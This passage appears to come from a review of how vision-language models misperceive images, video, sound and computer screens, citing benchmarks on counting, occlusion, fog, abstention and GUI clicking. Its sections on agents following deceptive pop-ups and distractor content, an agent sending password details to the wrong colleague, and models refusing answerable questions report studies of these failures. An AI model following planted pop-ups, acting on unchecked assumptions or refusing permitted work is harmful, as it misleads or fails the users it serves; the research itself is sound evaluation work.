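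The label "mirage-like" can also apply to answers from a model that reads the image properly. Suppose a scan shows pneumonia and the question hints at pneumonia too. A model that reads the scan properly will give the same answer with or without the scan, so its answer will count as mirage-like. The probes may therefore be detecting predictable questions rather than invented pictures. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the label a proxy and their evidence correlational.

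They also suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it builds a false picture internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on a radiology test whose questions reveal little about the answers. If they are right, removing clues to the answers from the text would prevent only the first kind. To show that the second kind exists, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the answers change too.

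### When a familiar object looks wrong

A more direct test is to change the picture so that the usual answer is wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo and made similar changes to animals, chess pieces and other familiar things. Leading models averaged 17% accuracy on the counting questions. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings helped trigger the usual answer.

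Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, did this with matched pairs. Each of their 554 pairs contains an ordinary picture and an edited copy with one count altered, such as a rabbit with four ears. Across 16 models, accuracy averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. (These are majority votes among 25 people for each picture, so one person alone would probably do slightly worse.)

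Poor counting doesn't explain most of this drop, because about 77% of the wrong answers on edited pictures gave the usual count. Each question had four options, so errors spread evenly across the three wrong ones would have given the usual count about a third of the time. When the models had to supply a number themselves, the figure was still about 74%. Missing parts misled the models more than extra ones. Models gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of pictures with something removed, and for 22 to 36% of those with something added.

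High accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to accuracy on edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the edited ones, where the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6%. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for these runs, so the commercial models might do better in normal use. But letting four open models reason raised their accuracy on edited pictures by only 3.8 points on average.

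The expectation seems to come from recognising the object in the picture. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts had the same effect. In the 14 open models, strengthening attention to the parts to be counted added 3.3 points, so the models had encoded some of the evidence but failed to use it. These gains are all small, and much of the problem remains unexplained.

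### When the picture and the text disagree

A false expectation can also come from the text that accompanies a picture. A caption may mention a cat, for example, when the photograph shows a dog. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models such pairs and asked what the picture showed or what the caption said. Models often answered from the other source instead, and the source they favoured varied by model. Some earlier researchers had described a "blind faith in text", while others had found models that favour the picture.

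Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation that fits both findings. They gave four open models 2,765 questions, each with a picture and a passage of text that supported different answers. For example, the text might describe a grey sky where the picture shows a blue one. Their formula for a model's preference is

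s = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V.

Here s is the logarithm of the odds that the model picks the text's answer over the picture's, and π₀ is its preference when it has only the question. The evidence from the text, e_T, is how far the text alone shifts that preference, and the evidence from the picture, e_V, is how far the picture alone shifts it. The weights β_T and β_V are how much each kind of evidence counts when the model has both.

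The researchers measured the evidence from each source by running each model with the text alone, the picture alone and neither. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one source damaged, then predicted the model's preferences on new questions with both damaged. The formula accounted for 69 to 86% of the variation in those preferences. A rule that follows whichever source the model is more sure of accounted for only 45 to 61%, so the models seem to blend the two sources.

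So a model may follow the text because the text is clearer, or because the model gives text more weight. The ratios below separate these two causes for a set of ordinary photographs. Multiplying them gives the text's influence relative to the picture's, excluding the starting preference.

| Model | Strength of text evidence ÷ picture evidence | Weight on text ÷ weight on picture | Pull of text ÷ pull of picture |
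|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.40 | 1.45 | 2.03 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.41 | 1.04 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.83 | 0.62 | 1.75 |

The last two models give the picture more weight, but the text still has a stronger pull because it states its answer outright. On scanned documents, where a legible picture is very informative, the text's relative pull on Qwen3.5 drops to 0.95, so the picture has slightly more influence. Mild blur reverses this. An agent given a shrunken screenshot may similarly rely more on what its instructions lead it to expect as the small print becomes harder to read.

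*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that when a prompt misstated how many objects were in a picture, models corrected it less often when the picture contained more objects. The same account may explain this. Large groups are harder to count, so the picture would supply weaker evidence against the prompt.

Barua and colleagues measured only which of the two answers a model preferred, without treating either as correct. *Mixed Signals* (2025) sets a better standard for practical use, under which a model that notices a conflict should report it and not commit to either source. A model that always follows the more reliable source could still fail that standard.

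### When the sound and the picture disagree

Models that process both sound and video usually rely more on the picture than on the sound. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the sights and sounds in 500 videos, half of which had soundtracks from other videos. A language model scored how closely the descriptions of the sound matched human captions. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 60% on the original videos and 23% on the mismatched ones, where it often named sounds that the visible objects might have made.

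The model had encoded much of the real sound. When the researchers translated its internal audio representations into words, these covered 61% of the sound events in the mismatched videos, including some that its descriptions left out. (This score counts any mention of the right sound, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 23%.) Blocking visual information from reaching the answer in the model's later layers improved its descriptions of mismatched sound. Blocking the audio did not make its descriptions of the original videos worse, presumably because the model could guess the sounds from the picture. As with benchmark questions that give their answers away, a good score on ordinary videos is weak evidence that the model used the audio.

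Models can make a similar error when a video is silent. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got only 8% of questions right on videos with the audio muted, answering "yes" 92% of the time. The correct answer was apparently always "no", so the result doesn't show whether the model imagined sounds or just tends to say "yes".

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, avoid this problem by mixing the parts of two real clips. Take the question "Is there a cello sound?" and two clips, one for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no. Each picture can go with each soundtrack, which gives four combinations. For each one, the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no". The audio effect, E_A, is the average change in that preference when only the sound changes, and the image effect, E_V, is the average change when only the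 picture changes. Their index is

|E_V| / (|E_A| + |E_V|).

Ma and Lin's index should be 0 for a question about sound. In two families of models it was close to one half, so the picture influenced the answer about as much as the sound did. This may be partly because models recognise things better by sight. *VGGSounder* (2025) found that most general-purpose models did substantially better from the picture alone than from the sound alone. The index doesn't distinguish between a model having stronger evidence from the picture and giving more weight to vision.

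Further training with rewards for correct answers barely changed the index. In most clips the picture and the sound support the same answer, so a model that identifies the cello by sight earns the full reward. Ma and Lin then trained a model on the mixed clips, using the soundtrack to determine the correct answer to each question about sound. On new questions, the index fell by 60%. When picture and sound disagreed, the share of answers that followed the sound rose by 13.7 percentage points.

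## What does a model do about the parts of a scene it cannot see?

If one rectangle overlaps the corner of another, most people say they see two rectangles, even though the visible part of the lower one is L-shaped. Psychologists call this amodal completion, inferring the hidden part of an object from the visible part. People do it constantly, because in almost any real scene some objects block others.

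A model that fills in something it can't see is not always making a mistake. The visible part of a rectangle gives strong evidence for its hidden corner, whereas a mirage response has no evidence to support it.

If a box covers one corner of a tray of cups set in neat rows, a person can still work out how many cups there are by assuming the rows continue under the box. Someone who saw a coin go under one of the cups can say where it is, but only from memory. Nobody can say what is written on the underside of a covered cup, so the right response is to decline to answer or ask for the box to be moved. A model that always fills in the gaps will do well on the first question and badly on the last, while a model that always declines will do the opposite.

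### Counting what a pattern implies

In *CAPTURE*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) tested how well models count objects when some are hidden. They took 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as bottle caps or bread rolls, and covered some of the objects with a black box. They also drew 1,250 simple images of 5 to 15 dots or squares. The prompt for the covered images told the models to assume that the pattern continued behind the box, so declining to answer was never correct.

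The score is an error rate, where lower is better. For a true count y and an answer ŷ, the error is

100 × |y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|).

GPT-4o counted 23 bottle caps where there were 19. The error is the difference divided by the sum, 4/42, or 9.5%. The count was 21% too high, so these figures are roughly half the usual percentage error. A response without a usable number counts as a 100% error.

| | Photographs, uncovered | Photographs, covered | Drawings, uncovered | Drawings, covered |
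|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% | 6.6% | 11.7% |
| People (100 images of each kind) | not tested | 3.8% | not tested | 0.9% |

Every model did worse with the box, but most of the error on photographs was there without it. The average drawing has 10 objects, 2.73 of them covered, so a program that counted the visible objects perfectly and ignored the hidden ones would have an error of about 16%. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL beat that, which suggests that they inferred some of what was hidden. InternVL2 and Molmo did not beat 16%. On the covered photographs, CountGD, a real program that counts only what is in view, had a lower error than any of the four models.

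They then gave three of the models the missing information. Listing the positions of all the objects as text cut the average error on covered photographs from 25.7% to 10.0%, and GPT-4o's error fell to 2.9%. Listing only the visible objects cut the average to 17.3%, so about half of the improvement came from information about objects that were never hidden. The two effects can't be fully separated, because a list of visible positions also makes the pattern easier to work out. Having an image generator fill in the covered area helped much less, with an average error of 23.2%, partly because the generator sometimes painted the wrong pattern.

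### Noticing that something is hidden

A model has to notice that part of a scene is hidden before it can infer what is there. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this step and harder ones in *Beyond the Visible*. They started with photographs of an object in full view, generated a second object that could plausibly be there, and pasted it in, often over part of the first, so they knew exactly what it hid. Their benchmark, O-Bench, has 1,365 such images and 4,588 questions of five types. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall of the 22 models they tested.

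| Question type | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one named object hide part of another? | Does the sailboat hide part of the building? | 84.5% | 97.0% | 50% |
| Is this object partly hidden? | Is part of the bottle hidden? | 76.7% | 96.7% | 50% |
| What does the whole object look like? | Choose the right description of a sign | 66.3% | 91.3% | 25% |
| What follows from the whole object? | How many tyres does the truck have? | 51.1% | 84.0% | 25% |
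| How much of it is hidden? | Choose a range five percentage points wide | 32.5% | 79.0% | 25% |
| Average | | 62.2% | 89.6% | 35% |

The human figures come from three volunteers, who each answered 500 questions. Reasoning before answering added about 5 points to the score of each of the three models tested with and without it.

Liu and colleagues name three failure patterns. The first is "an overly conservative bias", in which models tend to answer that nothing is hidden unless the evidence is very clear. When they misjudge how much is hidden, they usually guess too low. "Conservative" is an odd word for this, because an agent that mistakes the visible part of a form for the whole form has no reason to check for more, and so acts rashly.

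The researchers call the second pattern "fragile gestalt prediction", where "gestalt" means the complete object. Average accuracy at describing the whole object was 57.3% when less than a fifth of it was hidden, but fell to 36.8% when at least two fifths was hidden. The third pattern is trouble with quantities. Accuracy on the "how much" questions averaged 27.3% across all the models, barely above guessing.

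Questions about hidden parts are also easy to answer without the picture. Watahiki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Perception and Language*, gave models pairs of sentences about what a picture implied, one sensible and one not. One sensible sentence was that the back of a glass is probably shaped like its front. With English prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the sensible sentence 90% of the time with the picture and 88% with a blank image. O-Bench's wrong descriptions are close variants of the right one, which should make guessing without the picture harder, but Liu and colleagues don't report a test with blank images.

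### Remembering where something went

Finding the coin under the cup requires a different ability, tracking a hidden object over time. In the shell game, a performer hides a ball under one of several identical cups and swaps them around. No single frame is enough to locate the ball, because its position depends on every swap since it disappeared.

A vision-language model usually receives a video as separate frames, so in a shell game it has to reconstruct the hidden ball's path when it answers. According to *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026), earlier systems either described the cup's path in words or called a separate tracking program. The paper's method trains the model to keep track of the ball's position internally as the video plays.

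A model that follows a visible object well may still lose track of it once it is out of sight. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) examines whether models trained to predict video retain hidden objects. It cites earlier work in which video models followed objects into containers but fell far short of retaining them once they were hidden. An agent on a long computer task faces a similar problem with windows it has closed.

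### Does a model decline when the view doesn't settle the question?

Blocked views are a common reason why neither the scene nor the past supplies an answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) sorts 926 unanswerable questions about images by cause. In 44% of them, something hid the relevant detail or it was otherwise not visible, and in 52% the detail was too small or the resolution too low. (Some questions have more than one cause.)

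Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, built a test in which only the visibility changes. They generated 240 indoor scenes in 3D, chose a target object in each, and moved another piece of furniture in front of it. They measured visibility as

r = (target's visible pixels with the furniture there) / (its visible pixels with the furniture removed).

The questions were about the target's position, size or distance relative to something else. If r was below 5%, the researchers counted the target as fully hidden, and "cannot determine" was the correct answer. For partly hidden targets, human reviewers kept only questions that the visible part was enough to answer.

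| Model | Correct when the view settles the question | Chose "cannot determine" when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Guessing | 32.3% | 23.3% |

Newer models are not consistently better at this. GPT-5.4 declined less often than random guessing would, and much less often than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o also declined or got wrong many more answerable questions. The models did well when asked directly whether the target was visible, so a model can recognise that the sofa is hidden and still answer a question about its size.

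Some of those answers may be reasonable inferences. If the question implies there is a sofa in the room, and only the wardrobe is big enough to hide one, then the sofa is probably behind the wardrobe. That would settle some questions about position or distance, though not about size. The reviewers checked only the questions about partly hidden targets to see whether they could be answered, so it's hard to know how many answers this affects.

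Telling models to assess visibility before answering made them more cautious in general. GPT-5-mini's correct refusals rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%.

A model can also be too cautious. For *VB*, Tripathi (2026) photographed 100 scenes twice, changing one physical thing between shots, such as moving an object that covered a room number. In that example, the model had to say whether the number was clearly visible. All 300 scored items have a definite answer, so any refusal is unnecessary. GPT-5 refused 78 times, while GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 14 to 18 times each.

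Tripathi's prompt tells models not to guess, and GPT-5 is larger than GPT-5-mini, which almost never declined in the furniture test. Either difference could explain the gap in refusal rates. A refusal rate measured with one prompt is a poor guide to what a model will do with another.

When Claude Opus 4.5 had correctly said that a detail wasn't visible in the first photograph of a pair, it recognised that the detail was visible in the second only 57% of the time. The figure was 80% for GPT-4o and 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent with this weakness could move an obstacle, look again, and still conclude that it can't see the detail. The set of photographs is small, though, and they all come from one university campus and its surroundings.

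### Does confidence fall as the view gets worse?

Instead of having the model refuse, a developer could ask it how sure it is and hand uncertain cases to a person. This works only if the model reports lower confidence when it has less evidence.

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested this with artificial fog on 1,000 photographs. The standard formula for the light that reaches a camera through fog is

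I = J·t + B·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βz).

J is the light from the object, B is the brightness of the fog, z is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. The visibility V is the distance at which only 2% of an object's contrast is left, so V = 3.912/β. With a visibility of 10 metres, an object 5 metres away keeps about 14% of its contrast.

The models had to identify an object inside a red box from four options. As the fog thickened, accuracy stayed close to normal and then collapsed, falling halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. At 2 metres, the models were guessing. A model that knew this would have reported a confidence of about 25%. Four of the five models instead reported averages of between 61% and 100%, and the probabilities they assigned internally to their chosen answers averaged 68% to 84%. (The fifth was underconfident even on clear pictures.)

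But when the researchers added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models began choosing it around the point where accuracy collapsed, or slightly before. One model started choosing later when the option was a plain "I don't know". So these models do detect that the image is too poor, but their confidence scores don't reflect it. A developer would do better to offer an answer option that names the problem than to set a threshold on stated confidence.

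All five models are small, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, and they received the images at low resolution. Larger models vary in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In Tripathi's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate on the questions they answered. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence separated right from wrong answers best of the nine models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's less confident answers were slightly more likely to be right than its more confident ones.

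The fog study also shows that a model could pass older tests without being tested in fog thick enough to make it fail. A widely used set of image distortions includes fog at five levels of severity, but Fauzan and Surya calculate that these correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points across that range.

### Will a model take a second look?

Declining to say what is in a hidden part of a scene is safe but not very helpful if a small change of view would reveal it. An agent that can move the camera, zoom in or ask somebody to move an object out of the way should do that instead.

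Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can detect when they need another view. They showed pairs of similar objects, such as two chairs, from a position much closer to one of them, which made their apparent sizes misleading. GPT-5.4 went by apparent size in 61% of these cases. When asked to pick the most useful of five other views, it chose correctly 71% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But when it first had to decide whether it needed another view, it scored 28.5%, slightly below the 30% expected from guessing.

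The scoring shows where it went wrong. A model gets credit for judging the real sizes correctly straight away, or for declining and then picking the right view. GPT-5.4 judged the sizes correctly in 15.6% of cases and declined in 16.7%, so it could not have scored above 32.3% even if it had picked the right view every time. It usually failed to realise that it should look again. (For two of the open models, the published scores don't fit this rule, so the breakdown may be only approximate.)

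Models judge size better when someone gives them a second view of the scene. In a separate comparison, this raised the share of correct size judgments from 25% to 51%. A depth map of the original view raised it only to 33%, and also made answers more likely to follow the misleading appearance.

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask a person for help. In one of its seven scenarios, toy blocks hide an object, and the model's options include asking for the blocks to be moved, saying "I do not know", and choosing one of four guesses. If it asks for the move, it gets a new picture and another turn. GPT-5.2 never succeeded in this scenario, and its average number of requests rounds to zero.

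Across all seven scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 24.8%, the same as LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much older and smaller model. One scenario, which used awkward crops of photographs, raised GPT-5.2's average. It scored 93.6% there, almost without asking for anything. Without that scenario, GPT-5.2 averages 13% and LLaVA-1.5 averages 24%. De Min and colleagues suspect that the photographs were in GPT-5.2's training data. The model may also be good enough to recognise the crops, because the researchers had removed only the examples that were easy for the 22 models as a group.

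The older model doesn't necessarily understand better when to ask. The researchers found that some models make more requests mainly because they are less willing to say "I do not know". Their scoring also counts "I do not know" as a failure, the same as naming the wrong object. The two are very different for a system that acts on its answers, so a low score doesn't show that a model is unsafe. Hints about asking for help led to more requests but barely improved accuracy. Further training that rewarded useful requests worked better, and the improvement carried over to scenarios outside the training set.

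A robot can perform much better when it can move its camera to see more of a scene. *SaPaVe* (2026) compares versions of one robot control model with and without the ability to move its head camera. The average score across six sets of results was 36.2 with the camera fixed and 74.8 with it free to move. The developers had trained this model specifically to choose where to look, a skill that the training of most vision-language models has done little to encourage.

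### When people act on what a camera system reports

In October 2025, armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a camera system reported that he might have a gun. He had a crisp packet, not a gun. The system, made by Omnilert, is a specialised detector that scans footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like guns. It does not answer questions or reason about a scene. The student told the television station WBAL that he had been holding the packet with both hands and one finger out. That may have looked like a grip on a pistol, but no public account explains exactly what triggered the match.

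The system was designed to prompt a second look, and it did. The principal told families in a letter that the school district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after finding no weapon. But the principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, had reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. The armed officers who arrived were responding to the original alert, even though the security staff had correctly cancelled it.

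Driver-assistance systems leave much less time for checking. They steer and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road and take over if something goes wrong. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The regulator wanted to know whether the camera-based system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that the system caused the crashes.

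In January 2025, after two fatal night-time crashes into stationary vehicles, NHTSA reported that Ford's BlueCruise, which uses radar as well as a camera, had limits in detecting such vehicles and that poor lighting could reduce its performance. Ford had also designed the system not to respond to distant stationary objects at 62 miles an hour or more, to avoid braking for things that weren't there. This design reduces false alarms but misses more obstacles. The school's system made the opposite trade-off and relied on people to catch its false alarms.

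## What do models misread on a computer screen?

Screenshots are free of the glare, fog and dust that affect camera images. Their text is usually sharp, and a designer has tried to make the important parts easy to find. But an agent has to choose one exact point on the screen, and if it misses slightly, it can press a different button.

The target is usually small. *Focused Omni-Modal GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that in recorded smartphone sessions, the element to tap covers a median of 0.87% of the screen. On a 1080×2400 display, that is a square about 150 pixels wide. Desktop software is probably harder, because phone buttons have to be big enough for a thumb. The 32-pixel button in the earlier 4K example covers about 0.012% of its screen, a seventieth of the phone figure.

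Many controls also look alike. A spreadsheet's formula bar and a browser's search bar are both white rectangles near the top of the window, and a model with a high score on a standard test can confuse them. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reports this example and another in which a model that was supposed to click the "First Name" text box clicked the words "First Name" above it.

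Other information is out of view, such as the rest of a long page or the contents of a closed panel. Some is visible only as a colour or a faint mark, such as a tick in a small box or the thin outline around the field that will receive the next keystroke. An agent that misses the outline can type a password into the wrong field, even if it reads every word on the screen correctly.

### Does a model still find the button when the page looks different?

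Most tests of this skill show each screenshot once, with one fixed instruction. A model can do well on them partly by learning where a search box usually is. *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that each instruction is a single "best" description of the element, although users describe the same button in many ways.

Wang and colleagues varied both the page and the instruction. They took 390 steps from recordings of people using real websites. The recordings include the saved pages, so a browser could show each page in four versions: unchanged, at 70% zoom, with smaller text, and in a new visual style with some elements shuffled. Each version came with a direct instruction, which names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and a relational one, which gives its position ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). The researchers checked by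 hand that every instruction was unambiguous.

They tested three related open models with 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL is the base model. UI-TARS-1.5, which tended to click one patch too low in the coloured-square test, had a lot of extra training on screens. GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 with further training that rewarded accurate clicks. The table compares their scores on ScreenSpot-v2, a widely used set of fixed screenshots, with their scores on the new test, averaged over runs with and without step-by-step reasoning.

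| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | Direct, normal size | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, normal size | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 89.7% | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1 | 92.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Zooming out lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Across all runs, it turned 485 correct clicks into wrong ones and 241 wrong clicks into correct ones. The new visual style changed nearly as many outcomes, but 378 got worse and 320 got better, so the changes almost cancelled out. A website redesign could therefore leave an agent's average accuracy about the same and still break a task that used to work. Smaller text had no clear effect on average accuracy.

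Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where things are at a fixed scale, and they did see models click on whatever now occupied the target's old position. But smaller buttons are a simpler explanation for at least some of the lost accuracy. At 70% zoom, a button keeps only 49% of its area, so a click that is off by the same number of pixels is more likely to miss. The encoder also receives fewer pixels for each button. Moving the page without shrinking it would help to distinguish the two explanations.

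Relational instructions lowered accuracy far more, by 27 to 56 points. UI-TARS-1.5 did worse on them than the base model, despite its extra training on screens. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed UI-TARS-1.5's gap between direct and relational instructions from 63 points to 49, but it made GTA1 worse on both kinds. The researchers didn't train any of these models, so they can't say which difference in training was responsible.

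Some of these wrong clicks are errors in locating the target, not misreadings. In one example, the instruction was to click the link to the left of "Side effects". The model, using UI-TARS-style reasoning, correctly named the link, "Interactions", but then clicked a link to the right. The researchers describe several such types of failure but don't count them, so the scores combine misreadings with locating errors. They also give no human score for the relational instructions, and they didn't test any of the large commercial models.

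### The wrong "View Deal" button

In a blog post about the study, Wang and colleagues show one failure on a travel page that lists flights. UI-TARS-1.5 is instructed to click the "View Deal" button for flight "#2125, #2126". It clicks the right button at normal size, but at 70% zoom it clicks a "View Deal" button in an advertisement.

The words on the button aren't enough to identify it, because the advertisement uses the same ones. The model has to find the flight number and then work out which button belongs to it. This counts as a direct instruction in the data set, but like the relational instructions, it depends on the position of one element relative to another. At normal size, the model may have succeeded by using an easier clue, such as where that button usually appears on a travel site.

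The model may have clicked the advertisement because of its matching words, or because it appeared where the right button used to be. Repeating the test without the advertisement would help distinguish the two. If the model then clicked the right button, the matching words were probably the cause. If it clicked the same spot as before, the cause was probably the button's old position.

As with the misread address on the courier's form, the next screenshot would seem to confirm the mistake, because it would show a page with a deal on it. (This is one chosen example. On direct instructions, zooming out cost UI-TARS-1.5 about 6 points overall.)

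### Clicking what the screen suggests

The advertisement attracted a click because it resembled the target. Other distractors give the agent something else to do, such as accept a coupon that covers a shop's home page. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure how often an agent follows such distractors. It classes each action as correct, distracted (it followed the irrelevant content) or invalid (it matched nothing the agent could do on that screen). Counting only successes would treat an agent that accepts the coupon the same as one that tries to press a button that doesn't exist.

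The study has 1,198 simulated screens of four kinds:

- pop-up boxes on a shop's home page, which the agent should dismiss
- search results with one invented result among the real ones
- product recommendations with one invented product
- chat windows in which other people's messages suggest a different action from the one the user wants

Overall, GPT-4o chose a correct action 74% of the time and a distracted one 9% of the time. For GLM-4v, the most easily distracted of the ten models, the figures were 37% and 28%. The search and recommendation figures are harder to interpret because GPT-4 wrote the fake items to be appealing. An agent that picks one may have read the page correctly and made a reasonable choice among items it couldn't verify.

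The evidence from pop-ups is clearer. In those tests, the researchers also tried giving the models a text list of the available actions along with the screenshot, so the models did not have to find the buttons themselves.

| Model | Screenshot only: correct | Distracted | Invalid | With list: correct | Distracted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 73.0% | 26.0% | 0.9% |
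| GPT-4V | 67.4% | 6.6% | 26.0% | 83.3% | 16.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% | 11.9% | 10.8% | 77.9% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| MiniCPM | 14.6% | 27.9% | 57.5% | 52.0% | 47.7% | 0.3% |
| SeeClick | 6.6% | 2.2% | 91.2% | 78.3% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

The list nearly eliminated invalid actions for most of these models, but distracted actions rose for nine of the ten models in the study. Some of that rise was inevitable, since SeeClick, for example, could hardly follow a pop-up when 91% of its actions were invalid. A fairer measure is the distracted share of actions that were either correct or distracted, which rose for five models and fell for five when they were given the list. GPT-4o's share rose from 7% to 26%, while MiniCPM's fell from 66% to 48%. The three strongest models all got worse by this measure, so difficulty seeing the buttons can't be the main reason they followed pop-ups.

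A year later, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) got much lower figures in *MIRAGE-Bench*, where the agent received the pop-ups as text. They put the pop-ups into the accessibility tree, the text list of on-screen elements that software provides for screen readers and similar tools. To make the test repeatable, they froze an agent's run just before the critical decision and asked each model for the next action. Another model then judged whether the action was faithful to the task and the screen. Of 13 models, 11 failed on at most 2.1% of the pop-up cases. The other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed on 8.2% and 15.0%.

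Text may not always protect agents from pop-ups. The two studies used different tasks, pop-ups and scoring, and in the earlier one a text list made GPT-4o more distractible. The accessibility tree may help because it shows the pop-up as a separate box among many other page elements, whereas the list presented only a few options, all with equal standing. Neither study tested this explanation.

Text also did little to stop agents from acting on what they expected to see. In one *MIRAGE-Bench* case, an agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. It tried to switch from Mike Chen's conversation to Mark Johnson's, but the click didn't work. The accessibility tree still showed the conversation with Mike. The agent assumed that it had switched and sent Mark's information to Mike. Across cases where an action failed to have its usual effect, the models went wrong 21 to 56% of the time.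 When the user asked for something impossible on that page, they went wrong 35 to 65% of the time, for instance by clicking a button that wasn't there. (The judge model agreed with human scores in about three quarters of the cases that people checked, so these percentages are rough.)

### Does distraction build up over a task?

Testing a single decision in isolation can't show whether small distractions add up. Zhang, He and colleagues studied this in recordings of 29 smartphone apps, using steps they had kept out of training.

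At each step, Qwen2.5-Omni received the screen, sound, video and a history of earlier actions. It chose the right type of action, such as tapping or scrolling, 64.8% of the time at the first step but only 32.8% from the fourth step onward.

Zhang, He and colleagues call this "Sequential Distraction" and attribute it to errors that feed into later steps, like the misread address in the courier example. They trained a small add-on, FocusGUI, that estimates which inputs matter at each step and steers the model toward them. With FocusGUI, the model kept 86.8% of its first-step accuracy. Its rate of fully correct actions, including the position of the tap, rose from 38.7% to 46.7% over the same steps, so the later steps can't simply be harder.

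The evidence for a build-up is less direct than the name suggests. The benchmark appears to score each step against a recorded session. If so, a wrong tap could affect the model's history but not the next screenshot, and the decline might come from longer histories alone. The researchers also report that 90% of steps had at least one interfering input, but they counted an input as interfering if removing it made the right action even slightly more likely. If each of four inputs independently had an even chance of helping or hurting, 94% of steps (1 − 0.5⁴) would have at least one interfering input.

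### Misread colours in Wordle

In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. After each guess, a letter's tile turns green if the letter is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey if it isn't in the word. *AGI Is Coming... Right After AI Learns to Play Wordle* (Shekkizhar and Cosentino, 2025) tested OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent on about 200 games and had it report the colours after each guess. The agent solved 5.36% of the games.

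The agent reported a whole row of colours correctly 42% of the time after the first guess, but only 6% after the fifth. Its most common error was reporting a grey tile as yellow or green, and it often treated the game as won when it wasn't. Yet it could name colours in simple grids and read the numbers in a standard colour-blindness test, so it could distinguish the colours but didn't read them reliably in the middle of a task.

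Shekkizhar and Cosentino suspected that the errors came from how the model divided its screenshots. It cut each one into tiles 512 pixels wide, and a tile boundary ran through the middle of the Wordle grid, where accuracy was lowest. They didn't test this explanation by moving the grid. OpenAI's recent models use blocks of 32 pixels, so that boundary is gone. The researchers mention that OpenAI released a remedy in its o3 and o4-mini models around the time of the study. The 5.36% figure comes from one agent in early 2025 and is weak evidence of how a current one would do.

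### Would zooming in or more training help?

If a target is too small, a full-resolution crop can recover detail that shrinking the image removed, but it also cuts away the surroundings. A crop of the "View Deal" button that leaves out the flight number would make the two buttons harder to tell apart.

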